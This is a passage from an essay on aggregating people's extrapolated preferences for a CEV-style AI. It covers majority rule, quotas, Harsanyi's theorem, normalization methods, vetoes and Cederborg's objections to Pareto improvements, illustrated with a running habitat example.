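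The figure comes from a geometric limit on how many voters can prefer a challenger to the average of all the ideal points. A straight cut through the space separates the voters who prefer the challenger from those who prefer the average. If the population has the right shape, at most 1 − 1/*e* of the voters, or about 63.2%, can be on the challenger's side.

The assumption about the population is the doubtful one for CEV. If 80% of people share one ideal and 20% share another, the average lies between the two camps, and the larger camp's ideal beats that average with 80% of the vote. The 64% result therefore works best for people who are already alike, and people whose idealized wishes conflict may well not be.

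### Whether reflection makes preferences orderly

All these quotas guard against the worst case. If every possible ranking were equally common, cycles would become more likely as the numbers of voters and options grew. But real preferences are more structured, and several political scientists argue that cycles are rare. Extrapolation might make them even rarer.

Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles then can't occur. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites. Dasgupta and Maskin showed that if preferences are orderly enough for at least one voting rule to meet a list of conditions much like May's and Arrow's, including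 that nobody can gain by misreporting, majority rule is the only rule that meets them.

Real people cannot have unlimited information and time, but Deliberative Polls give them more of both. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses data from nine of these polls on thirteen issues, including Texas electricity policy, the British monarchy and a regional airport. In each poll, researchers interviewed a random sample of people, sent them balanced briefing papers, and brought them together for a weekend to hold small-group discussions and question competing experts. The participants ranked the same three to five options before and after this process.

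List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one line. That share rose by 10 percentage points on average, but the increase depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | +14.1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | +11.6 |
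| High | 3 | 75.1% | −0.6 |

The 75.1% is less impressive than it looks because the high-attention issues had only three options each. With three options, at least two thirds of people fit the same line if no one is indifferent between options. After a rough correction for this, List and colleagues still found gains only on the issues with low or moderate attention.

Learning seems to have helped make participants' rankings more orderly. Orderliness rose by 14.7 points among those who knew more at the end and by 5.2 points among those who knew less. On the high-attention issues, it rose by 8.1 points in the better-informed half and fell by 10.6 in the other half. This is mildly encouraging for CEV, because its idealized people would know far more than participants in a weekend meeting.

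However, agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. Participants often came to see the question in the same terms but still disagreed about the answer. The majority winner also changed on eight issues, so how long an AI extrapolates people's wishes could affect which option wins, even if majority preferences never form a cycle.

The polls are a reasonable stand-in for the first steps of extrapolation. *Deliberative Distortions* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues) describes the hope that deliberation moves people toward the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which is close to what CEV requires. The paper also reports claims that group discussion pushes people toward uniformity, toward extremes, or toward the views of dominant participants. An AI that modelled people growing up together would have to decide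 which of these influences to include.

Options for generating electricity fall fairly naturally on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, but there is no obvious line on which to place the ideal worlds of a devout Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian. More reflection might show them that they disagree along several dimensions at once, in which case single-peakedness could not be relied on to prevent majority cycles.

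### The habitat under a vote

Majority voting among the hundred people in the habitat produces no cycles, because everyone's preferences are single-peaked when the outcomes are ordered by how much they change the habitat (A, B, C, default). Sixty people have their peak at A, so the median voter is one of them, and majority rule selects A. It beats each of the other outcomes by 60 to 40, while the ten people who dread it lose 20 points each. Single-peaked preferences ensure that there is a winner, but a minority may still find that winner disastrous.

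A two-thirds quota requires 67 votes. The next table shows how many people would vote to replace each starting point with each alternative, and where the group ends up if it keeps voting until no alternative reaches 67.

| Already in place | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Votes for the default | Final outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Default | 60 | 90 | 100 | – | B |
| C | 60 | 90 | – | 0 | B |
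| B | 60 | – | 10 | 10 | B |
| A | – | 40 | 40 | 40 | A |

If the group starts from the default, A doesn't have enough votes to replace it, but B and C both do. Ninety people prefer B to C, so the group settles on B. But if the habitat is already fully developed, no alternative has enough votes to replace A. Like the coherence score, a quota favours whatever is already in place.

The sixty therefore have a reason to develop the habitat before the AI counts any votes. If they succeed, the rule that would have blocked plan A protects the development, because they need only 34 votes to keep it. To prevent this, a designer would again need a baseline other than the status quo.

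The result also depends on the quota. Starting from the default, a quota of 51 to 60 votes leads to A, 61 to 90 leads to B, and anything higher leads to C. Even a unanimity rule lets the AI open the habitat to visitors, because it requires everyone's approval but not strong approval.

Yudkowsky saw a similar problem in his own coherence rules, which he worried would make it too hard to get enough agreement for large leaps away from the programmers' initial solution. He thought a sufficiently strong win might have to be allowed to rewrite the AI's first procedure without a compromise. A quota can become entrenched in the same way. If replacing a two-thirds rule takes two thirds of the votes, just over a third of voters can keep it in place indefinitely.

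### Majorities that harm the rest

A moderate supermajority quota may do little to protect a minority. In Yudkowsky's example, an 80% bloc votes to disenfranchise the other 20%, and it would succeed under a two-thirds or three-quarters rule. The quota would have to be above 80% to block that vote, and above 90% to protect the ten people in the habitat from a united ninety.

He considered writing inalienable rights into the AI to rule out such outcomes, but decided against it. Other people might not share his view of those rights, and he thought that imposing it on them would amount to taking over the world. He also guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He hoped that people's extrapolated volitions would add a bill of rights, and he left room for a "Last Judge", someone who could inspect the result and shut the AI down. These safeguards protect the 20%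 only if the majority is decent enough to want them protected or the judge objects to the result.

Yudkowsky also thought a majority should sometimes prevail over individuals' extrapolated wishes. A six-month-old's wishes, extrapolated without anyone else's, might not include growing up into an ordinary human being. If 95% of people would insist that infants get that chance, he was inclined to side with them. A rule that never lets a majority interfere would prevent persecution, but it would also prevent this kind of care.

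A small majority with weak preferences can do great harm. Thomas Cederborg has described a 51% majority whose members agree on everything at issue and would mildly like to see the other 49% harmed. They get their way under any Condorcet rule, which selects an option whenever it beats every other option head to head, because their favourite beats every alternative by 51 to 49. No cycle can arise, so it doesn't matter how the rule resolves cycles.

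If each of the 51 gains one point from the harm and each of the 49 loses a hundred, majority rule allows the harm even though the total loss is 4,900 points and the total gain is 51. A two-thirds quota would prevent this, provided that the default leaves the 49 unharmed. A rule that weights preferences by strength would also prevent it on these numbers, and a random draw would give the 49 a chance of avoiding the harm.

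Majority rule itself gives the 49% no protection if the majority still wishes to harm them after reflection, though reflection might remove the wish to harm anyone, as Yudkowsky hoped. A majority can also do serious damage without any ill will, as the sixty who want the whole habitat developed would do to the ten.

### Why politics restrains majorities

Ordinary democracies also let majorities win, but a bare majority seldom does everything it might mildly enjoy at the minority's expense. One reason is that majorities shift from issue to issue, so people who expect to lose some votes have a reason not to treat losers badly. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that any two majorities must share at least one member, but that often no single majority agrees on all the issues. In the vote about the water, each item has a majority of two, but no two people want the same pair of items,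 so everybody wins some votes and loses others.

A solid majority has no such reason, but persecution still takes police, prisons and money, and victims may resist, emigrate, or stop working and paying taxes. A thin majority is also easy to split. The 49 become the majority if they can offer two of the 51 something those two want more than a mild pleasure. A weak wish to harm people often goes unfulfilled because few who hold it would give up much to act on it. These restraints can fail, as when white majorities across much of the American South maintained segregation for generations despite what they lost by it.

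A dominant AI could remove most of these burdens. It could carry out the wish of the 51% without requiring their money or effort, putting them at risk, or needing the labour or consent of the 49%. If it also made a permanent decision after a single count, the 49% would have no later election to win. The designer could require the AI to count again every ten years, but a majority that held together would win each time. To restore the restraint that these burdens now provide, she would have to find out what the 51% would give up to get their way.

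## Counting how strongly people care

The most direct way to account for what people would give up is to add everyone's gains and losses and choose the plan with the largest total. In the habitat example, these totals are the coherence scores at *k* = 1, which are 10 for plan A, 220 for B, 110 for C and 0 for the default. The AI would therefore choose plan B and develop half the habitat, whereas a majority vote would develop all of it.

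There is no threshold, so the AI acts on any net gain. Adding also doesn't favor the status quo, because a different starting point shifts every total by the same amount. Plan B wins whether the habitat starts untouched or fully developed. But adding requires interpersonal comparison, which means judging whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Yudkowsky also needed such a judgment when he let a strong preference among 10% of people counter a weak one among 60%.

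### Harsanyi's argument for adding

A designer could instead multiply people's scores, or look only at whoever does worst. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding in 1955, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with little mathematics. Applied to an AI, the premises are:

- Each person's preferences among gambles follow expected utility theory. That is, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that she prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability.
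- The AI's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory as well.
- If everyone likes one gamble at least as much as another, the AI ranks it at least as high, and it ranks it higher if someone also likes it more.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the result for two people sharing fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana counts as 1 and a coconut as 0 on each person's own scale. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so an apple is worth 0.6 to her. Suppose also that a strawberry is worth 0.8 to Bob, measured the same way.

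Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the second, one of them gets the fruit they like and the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent between the tosses, and the AI must be too. If *V* is the value the AI gives an outcome, then

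½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither) = ½*V*(only Ann) + ½*V*(only Bob).

With *V*(neither) set to 0, this becomes *V*(both) = *V*(only Ann) + *V*(only Bob). The addition follows from how probabilities combine and the rule that the AI must be indifferent when everyone else is, so it doesn't need to be assumed separately.

Ann's apple is worth 0.6 of whatever value the AI places on giving her a banana instead of a coconut. If that value is *w* for Ann and *v* for Bob, the outcome where both get their fruit is worth 0.6*w* + 0.8*v*. The general result has the same form, in that the AI must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities.

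The premises require *w* and *v* to be positive but do not otherwise determine them. A designer who gave her own utility a thousand times the weight of anyone else's would satisfy all three premises. In the habitat, equal weights select plan B. If each of the sixty counts three times, plan A wins with 490 points to B's 460. If each of the ten counts four times, plan C wins with 170 to B's 160. Only the default can never win, because everyone prefers plan C to it, so unanimity had already excluded it.

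### Objections to the premises

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes Diamond's example, in which two people have equal claims to something that only one can have. Giving it to either is equally good, so under expected utility theory tossing a coin is no better than handing it to one of them. Yet the toss seems fairer, which is presumably why Arbital's helper flips a coin over the juice. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the loser still gets a fair chance, which should be counted in her score.

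Amartya Sen made a different criticism, that Harsanyi's theorems have little to do with utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) discuss it in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. Utilities represent how people choose among gambles, and they need not be proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have about 3.2. Adding utilities favours the equal distribution, though total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem is still important because it links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk.

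The objection matters less for extrapolated volition than for utilitarianism. A scheme meant to serve people's wishes can reasonably count their wishes about risk, though it still needs the weights.

### Where the weights could come from

Harsanyi thought that people who lack the facts to compare utilities must still act as if they had compared them. Anyone who satisfies his premises gives Ann some weight relative to Bob, whether or not any fact supports that weight. This is a good reply to a designer who hopes to follow the premises without comparing utilities, but it doesn't help her choose the weights.

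Harsanyi (1955) argued in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much factual information about individuals is available. An AI that could extrapolate everybody's volition would have more of this information than any economist has had, which might help give the weights an objective basis.

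The AI would still need to know which facts count. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several ways to put a unit on well-being, each of which relies on an assumption. One could count the smallest differences in pleasure a person can notice, but then someone who notices finer differences counts as gaining more from the same pay rise. One could use hormone levels or the firing rates of neurons, but then the same change in the body must always mean the same change in well-being. Or one could ask how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match a large benefit to one person, which assumes that benefits to different people add up.

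Mononen found a way to infer the weights from a society's choices. Suppose a society cares partly about average utility and partly about whoever is worst off. The pattern of its choices changes when a different person becomes the worst off, and that change reveals how the society compares the two people's utilities. Mononen proves that one can often recover both the weights and the utilities from such a society's ranking, but not from the ranking of a society that simply adds up utilities. A designer, however, has no collective ranking to examine yet, because she is still trying to construct one.

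Rough comparisons may be enough for some decisions. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, looked for a middle way between theories that assume exact comparisons and those that allow none. In the habitat, plan B wins as long as no person's points count more than 2.75 times as much as anyone else's. An AI that could establish this would not need the exact weights, but it would need much better information if two plans were nearly tied.

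### Putting everyone on the same scale

A designer who can't directly compare how strongly different people care can normalize their scores by stretching or shrinking each person's scale until some feature of it is the same for everyone. Range normalization sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Here are the normalized scores for one member of each group in the habitat, with the totals for all hundred people.

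| Outcome | One of the 60 | One of the 10 | One of the 30 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: develop all | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 60.0 |
| B: develop half | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 68.2 |
| C: open to visitors | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 37.0 |
| Default: leave alone | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 15.1 |

Plan B still wins after range normalization, but narrowly. On the original scores, plan A would only tie if all thirty people who favour B came to feel as the sixty do. After normalization, plan A would win if six of them did. The margin shrinks because moving from the default to plan A originally hurt each of the ten five times as much as it helped each of the sixty, and now hurts each of the ten slightly less than it helps each of the sixty.

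Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish three possible reasons for shrinking the ten's disaster in this way. One might believe that the difference between best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone. One might accept that some people care more, yet think it unfair that a person with very strong preferences should get her way on everything. Or one might believe that there is no fact about who cares more, and still want an equitable way to decide. The first reason is hard to believe in the case of the ten, but the other two don't depend on it.

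Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject range normalization in favour of a method based on variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. They wrote mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the arithmetic is the same for a population whose members hold different theories. For example, a population might include utilitarians whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and an absolutist who thinks lying is always wrong. If a murderer is at the door and a lie would save a family, the few lives at stake are a minute fraction of the utilitarians' range, but lying is at the very bottom of the absolutist's. After range normalization, one absolutist would outweigh a hundred million utilitarians, because he uses his whole scale on an everyday choice while they keep most of theirs for catastrophes.

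Variance normalization divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which gives utilitarians of this kind more influence over everyday choices. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two arguments that this gives everyone an "equal say". The first is geometrical. Someone who is indifferent among all the options has no influence, so we can measure a person's say by how far their scores are from complete indifference. If we use straight-line distance, everyone has an equal say when their standard deviations are equal. But if distance means the largest gap on any single option, the same argument supports range normalization.

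Their second argument borrows the idea of voting power. They measure a person's power by how much a little extra weight for her would improve the decision by her own standards, before anyone knows how the others will vote. Making that improvement equal for everybody also leads to variance normalization. Counting only her chance of changing the result, and ignoring how much the change matters to her, leads to a different method.

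In the habitat, variance normalization gives plan B 143 points relative to the default, plan A 123 and plan C 59. Both methods put plan B first here, but both remove most of its original lead.

Both methods are sensitive to the list of options. With only plans A and B, normalization gives every person the same gap between her two scores, so both methods become majority rule and plan A wins by 60 to 40. Suppose instead that the AI adds to the original list a plan to flood the habitat, which everyone scores at −20. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the scale of the sixty from 4 points to 24 and leaves the scale of the ten unchanged. Under range normalization, plan A then drops from second place to below the default. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the normalization research, notes that every normalization that respects unanimous preferences and has no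 dictator depends on irrelevant options in this way. All of them can also be manipulated by lying. An AI that reads volitions directly doesn't need to rely on people's reports, but people who know the rule could still try to cultivate the preferences it rewards.

One response is to normalize over all the decisions the AI might face instead of separately for each one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this because separate normalization can produce cycles across decisions and leaves out the fact that some decisions matter more to one person than to another. The designer then has to say which options the AI might face and how likely each is.

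### The person who wants exactly one thing

Thomas Cederborg's objection to variance normalization depends on that list. Suppose there are *N* equally weighted options, and one person gives her favourite a score of 1 and every other option 0. Her average score is 1/*N* and her variance is (1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*), so for large *N* her standard deviation is about 1/√*N*. Dividing her scores by that standard deviation puts her favourite about √*N* above every other option.

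An ordinary person might like half the options and dislike the other half equally. After normalization, the gap between a liked option and a disliked one is 2. With a hundred options, the person with one wish has a gap of about 10, so she can outvote nearly five ordinary people who all oppose her. With 10²⁰ options, her gap is 10¹⁰, and she can outvote about five billion.

She gets this power from the share of the options she accepts. If she is equally happy with a fraction *p* of them and rejects the rest, her gap is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

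| Share of options she accepts | Gap after variance normalization | Ordinary opponents she can match |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 5 billion |

The extreme result needs several assumptions. The options must be finite in number and equally weighted. The AI must divide the future finely enough that her favourite is one possibility among 10²⁰, perhaps by treating every arrangement of every tree as a separate option. She must also place no value on near misses, so that a future with one tree out of place is no better to her than the worst imaginable future. The others must not have equally narrow wishes, or they would each have the same gap and she would have no advantage.

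Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not generally need equal weights. They would weight each option by how likely the decision-maker thought she was to face it before she had any evidence. That replaces 1/*N* with a probability, and if the probability is 1%, the person with one wish outvotes only five people. But a very specific future is also very improbable, so a person whose one wish is for such a future can still outvote many people.

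A defender of variance normalization can say that she has no more than an equal say. She is indifferent about everything else, so she has put all her influence into the one outcome she cares about, like a voter who saves up her votes for years and casts them together. This seems fair over many unrelated decisions. It is much less reassuring if an AI makes a single, permanent choice among all possible futures, because her favourite is always one of the options and the billions who lose have no later decision in which to use their own influence.

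Range normalization avoids the problem, since her gap can never exceed 1, but it brings back the problem of the absolutist. A designer could instead use variance normalization and cap the largest gap, but a low cap would work much like range normalization, and a high one would still let one person outvote thousands. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider a method based on average distance from the median option, which does even worse here because the gap grows in proportion to *N* itself.

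The same formula gives enormous weight to the objection of someone who accepts every option except one. This is welcome if that option is her own torture, but less welcome if it is the future that everyone else wants.

### Values without a price

Some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. Baum gives the example of one person who thinks excessive pollution should be categorically forbidden and another who thinks the same about stopping anyone from driving as they like. An AI that tried to measure these convictions might find that both have infinite strength, in opposite directions. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the AI could not add them together. Baum notes that the designer could forbid infinite strengths, but that this would misrepresent what such people believe.

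These values also conflict with Harsanyi's first premise. Expected utility theory requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the risk of C is small enough. A person who would not accept even a one-in-a-trillion risk of violating a sacred value does not meet this requirement, so she has no ordinary utility function.

But few people live that way. Someone who calls pollution absolutely wrong may still heat her home and travel to see her children. After thinking about this for a long time, she might decide that she cares about pollution a great deal, but not infinitely. The AI would then have a finite strength to count, drawn from her own reflection. If she decided instead to stop heating her home, the problem would remain.

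People may also be unable to compare two things even when they rank neither absolutely above the other. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend Harsanyi's result to people who leave some comparisons open. They represent each such person with a set of utility functions, and society with a set of ways to add them up. For example, the ten might know only that plan A is between 20 and 200 points worse than the default. Plan B would beat plan A at every number in that range, so the AI would not need to settle on an exact number. This helps when people are undecided, but not when two people are each quite certain that no gain could compensate for breaking their rule.

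A cap may be the best available answer for them, even though it does not describe how much they care. It limits how much one person's conviction can influence everyone else, which is the second of the three reasons for normalizing. A believer who objects that nothing could outweigh her value would have to explain why the opposite value, held just as firmly, should not get the same treatment.

### Wishes about other people's lives

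A sum counts every preference, including a wish to hurt somebody. Adding protected the 49 from the mild malice of the 51 only because the 49 had so much to lose. If 99 people would each gain 2 points from harming one person who would lose 100, the total favours the harm by 198 to 100. Normalization can remove even the protection that the 49 had. If the only options are to harm them or leave them alone, normalization gives everyone's preference equal weight, so the 51 win.

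Harsanyi favoured leaving hostile preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, out of the sum. An AI following this rule would still count the person's other wishes as usual, such as those for food and friendship. Baum considers the more drastic option of excluding antisocial people altogether, but finds it hard to apply because somebody has to define who is antisocial, and ideas about madness and deviance have changed a great deal over time.

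Excluding wishes raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A person may want a rich neighbour to lose money because she envies him or because she believes he got it unjustly. She may want a murderer to suffer because she is cruel or because she thinks justice requires it. Her scores can be the same whichever motive she has, so the AI has to look at her reasons. It could ask whether she would still want the result if it did the other person no harm. Someone who wants a house demolished to improve her view would be just as content if its owner moved it elsewhere, but someone who wants the owner to suffer would not. The test separates these two cases, but the wish to punish a murderer fails it whether the motive is cruelty or justice.

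The designer also has to make this choice in advance. If she lets people vote on which wishes are hostile, she needs to decide whether hostile wishes count in that vote. Her best defence is that she expects to rarely need the exclusion. Fred's extrapolated volition rejected his own hatred, and if other people's do the same, a filter for hatred will have little to remove. If it removes a lot, either idealization has failed to do what Yudkowsky hoped or the filter is removing wishes that people would endorse on reflection.

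A broader proposal would exclude every wish about how others live, kind or unkind. This would stop popular people from counting more than once. Without the exclusion, if Ann has ten friends who each care half as much about her losses as she does, a loss to her counts six times, while the same loss to someone without friends counts once. One objection is that Ann's friends do lose something when she suffers, and ignoring that loss would misdescribe what they want.

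The broader exclusion would also discard moral objections. Suppose the ten never visit the habitat and gave their −20 because they believe destroying it is wrong. If the AI ignores all their scores, the totals become 210 for plan A, 240 for B and 90 for C. Plan B still wins, but if it were impossible, the AI would choose plan C by 110 to 10 if it counted the ten's scores, and plan A by 210 to 90 if it ignored them.

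Leaving out wishes about other people would be even harder if moral judgments were all the AI had to work with. The legal scholar Matthew Adler examined that case in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016). On some ideal-advisor theories, moral facts consist in what a community of idealized advisors would prefer. Adler used the tools that Arrow developed for voting to ask whether the advisors could still disagree after idealization, and what the moral facts would be if they did. The advisors' preferences are about how everyone should fare, so a rule that discarded preferences about other people would have nothing left to combine.

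It is also less clear that strength should count in such a case. If Ann loses her home, the size of her loss is a reason to prevent it. But how strongly an outvoted adviser felt about a moral question seems a poor guide to whether she was right, and counting it would favour zealots. A better measure would be how much she thinks is at stake, since she can calmly judge one plan far worse than another. But if one adviser measures the stakes in lives and another in broken promises, the AI still needs a way to convert between the two.

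## Vetoes and individual rights

An AI that adds up everyone's preferences will sacrifice one person whenever the others gain enough. A veto prevents this by letting someone block a plan however much other people want it. A designer could choose among several kinds of protection:

- Under a universal veto, any person can block any plan for any reason.
- Under a personal veto, each person can block only what concerns herself.
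- Under a group veto, any group above a certain size can block a plan.
- A fixed right forbids the AI to treat people in a certain way, and no vote can remove it.

### What each veto would do to the habitat

Giving everyone in the habitat a veto has the same effect as requiring unanimity. Only plan C and the default remain, because forty people prefer the default to plan A and ten prefer the default to plan B.

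The effect of a group veto depends on how many people it takes to block a plan. If it takes 11, B survives as well as C, and if it takes 41, all three plans do. When everyone has a preference, a veto for any 34 people out of a hundred is the same as a quota of 67 votes. The two rules differ when many people don't care. Suppose 15 people want a footpath, 5 oppose it, and 80 don't mind. The footpath fails the quota with only 15 votes, but 5 opponents are too few to veto it.

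Group vetoes can also block protections for other people. In Northern Ireland's Assembly, a large enough group of members can demand that a measure win support from both unionists and nationalists. The rule was meant to keep either community from dominating the other. In 2015 the Democratic Unionist Party used it to block same-sex marriage after a narrow majority had voted in favour.

The AI has to know why the ten object before it can apply a personal veto. They can block plan A if it would destroy their homes, but not if they live elsewhere and simply think it wrong, even though their scores are the same in both cases. If plan A would destroy their homes and plan B would only spoil a view they like, their veto removes A but not B, and the AI needs another rule to choose between B and C.

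A fixed right against losing one's home would also rule out plan A. If the ten would happily move in exchange for better houses, they could decline to use their vetoes, but a right that even its holders cannot give up would prevent the exchange.

The designer must also decide whether the veto belongs to the living person or to her extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He thought that if Americans from 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. That is a good reason not to let living people veto everything their descendants might do. But he also mentioned a future in which everyone is uploaded (their minds run on computers) whether they like it or not. If a woman refuses uploading today but her extrapolated volition consents, a veto held by the extrapolated volition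 doesn't protect her in any way she would recognize.

### When personal vetoes clash

In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that even modest-seeming personal vetoes can conflict with what everybody wants. His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man, whom Sen calls lewd, would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

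| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | prude reads it | lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | prude reads it | lewd man reads it | nobody reads it |

The choice between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it seems to be the prude's own business, and he prefers nobody, which rules out giving it to him. The choice between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it is the lewd man's business, and he wants to read it, which rules out leaving it unread. That leaves the lewd man reading it, but both men would rather the prude did. Respecting both men's private choices therefore conflicts with respecting their unanimous preference.

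The two men could make a deal in which the prude reads the book and the lewd man doesn't. However, the prude would still rather not read it, so somebody would have to check that he did. An AI could do that easily, but it would be supervising what a man reads in his own home. The AI could instead ignore each man's wishes about the other's reading, in which case the lewd man gets the book. Sen took the example as a reason to doubt that unanimous preferences should always prevail. A designer who promises both personal vetoes and Pareto improvements has to say which promise takes priority when they conflict.

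Personal vetoes can even conflict with each other, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed with an example. Suppose Ann wants her walls to match Bob's, Bob wants his to be different from hers, and the AI may not choose any outcome in which someone would prefer another colour on their own walls. Bob can object if the colours match, and Ann can object if they differ, so the AI has no outcome it may choose.

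In ordinary life this is not a serious problem, because a right to decorate one's house is permission to paint it, not a guarantee of liking the result. Ann and Bob can each paint their own walls, even though one of them ends up annoyed. An AI that works out what people would want and then arranges it for them does not have this easy solution. It would have to leave some choices to people, including choices they will predictably regret.

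### Universal vetoes among billions

If everyone has a veto, a plan becomes less likely to pass as the population grows. Suppose each of eight billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a plan, independently of everyone else. On average, eight people will object. The chance that nobody does is 0.999999999 to the power of eight billion, which is about *e*⁻⁸, or 0.03%. For the plan to have an even chance of passing, each person's probability of objecting would have to fall to about one in 11.5 billion.

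If one person can veto the plan, it passes only about once in 3,000 times, but if a veto takes twenty people, the same plan is blocked only about once in 4,000 times.

Objections would not be independent, because people who share a religion may object together and CEV's idealized people influence one another. For the same average number of objectors, clustering makes it more likely that nobody objects. The AI could also search thousands of very different plans and might find one that offends no one. But searching won't help if two people object to opposite things, so that every plan offends one of them.

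### Whether a powerful AI could leave nobody worse off

Thomas Cederborg thinks that humanity contains such pairs. A researcher who writes as Davidad had proposed allowing an AI to make only Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Cederborg replied, in the comments on his own post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, that no such improvements exist for billions of people, because any powerful AI would make somebody worse off.

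In his example, Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world, whatever it gave him. Bob considers Dave a heretic, and Dave strongly objects to being punished. If the AI punishes Dave, Dave is worse off than he would be with no AI. If it doesn't, Bob is worse off. No AI can therefore be an improvement for everyone in a group that includes them both, even if the group has billions of other members.

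Cederborg argues that Bob is less unusual than he sounds. Many people would condemn someone who saw a serious crime and could safely have called the police but didn't. Many think that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and many care who holds power as well as how they use it. These examples show that the parts of Bob's morality are common, but not that many people combine them and would accept no compensation. Even if only one person in a billion did, though, there would be eight such people in a population of eight billion.

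A commenter estimated only a 20% chance that such objections rule out every Pareto improvement. He gave a 20% chance that Bob's values would not survive extrapolation. He gave a 50% chance that some improvement would avoid the objection, perhaps by creating an AI that cannot punish Dave and so has no duty to, or by creating many human-level AIs that don't determine the world's fate. He was 80% confident that extrapolated minds with unlimited time would find some cleverer solution. He described these figures as rough.

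Cederborg replied that extrapolation would have to change everyone like Bob, and that Bob would regard creating an AI that cannot punish as another way of failing to punish. He also argued that if one person demands what another refuses, a smarter AI will only be more certain that it can't satisfy both. He is right about the pair as he describes them, but whether any such pair would remain after extrapolation is an unanswered empirical question.

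The conflict need not involve hatred. In another of Cederborg's examples, Intef and Ahmose follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once took the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which later fell into ruin. Intef thinks that anyone with the power to restore the older temple must do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Both temples need the same stones, and almost everyone else would be content with either. Intef and Ahmose each regard an AI that makes the wrong choice as unfit to rule.

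### What it means to be worse off

Cederborg's argument depends on counting Bob as worse off when Dave goes unpunished. Bob is worse off if that means getting an outcome he likes less, but not if it means that his own life goes worse, because Dave's escape doesn't affect Bob's health, home or friendships. As Cederborg observed, economists who call a policy a Pareto improvement normally ignore anyone who would be upset to see heretics prosper.

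A designer can also ignore preferences about other people's lives, and there may then be many Pareto improvements. A free cure for a disease, for example, might make many lives better and none worse. But she then has to explain which things belong to whose life, as she does with personal vetoes. Bob may say that living under an unethical ruler is bad for him, much as a citizen of a dictatorship might say so even if the police never bother her.

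The baseline also matters. The commenter suggested comparing each plan with a world where the AI exists but does nothing. Bob then can't complain about the AI's existence, because it exists either way. Cederborg answered with a second Bob, who thinks a machine that never acts isn't in charge of anything, so he tolerates the idle AI but objects once it acts.

Both objections can arise in the habitat. Suppose one of the hundred decides that no machine should govern the land, and his objection outweighs his liking for plan C. If the baseline is a world without the AI, he can block every plan. If the baseline is an idle AI and he objects only to the machine's existence, plan C goes through, because the machine exists either way. If he objects to the machine acting, he can block plan C under either baseline.

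Changing the baseline can also transfer a veto from one group to another. If the habitat is already fully developed and the AI measures harm from that state, each of the sixty can block any change. If it measures harm from the untouched habitat, the sixty have no complaint about plan C, which leaves each of them a point above that baseline. The ten can then insist on restoring the habitat, since plan A leaves them 20 points below the baseline.

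An AI that finds no Pareto improvement does nothing, and its inaction also harms people. About sixty million people die each year. If the AI could have saved many of them, Bob's veto would protect Dave from punishment but might also leave him to die of a cancer the AI could have cured.

### A say over wishes about oneself

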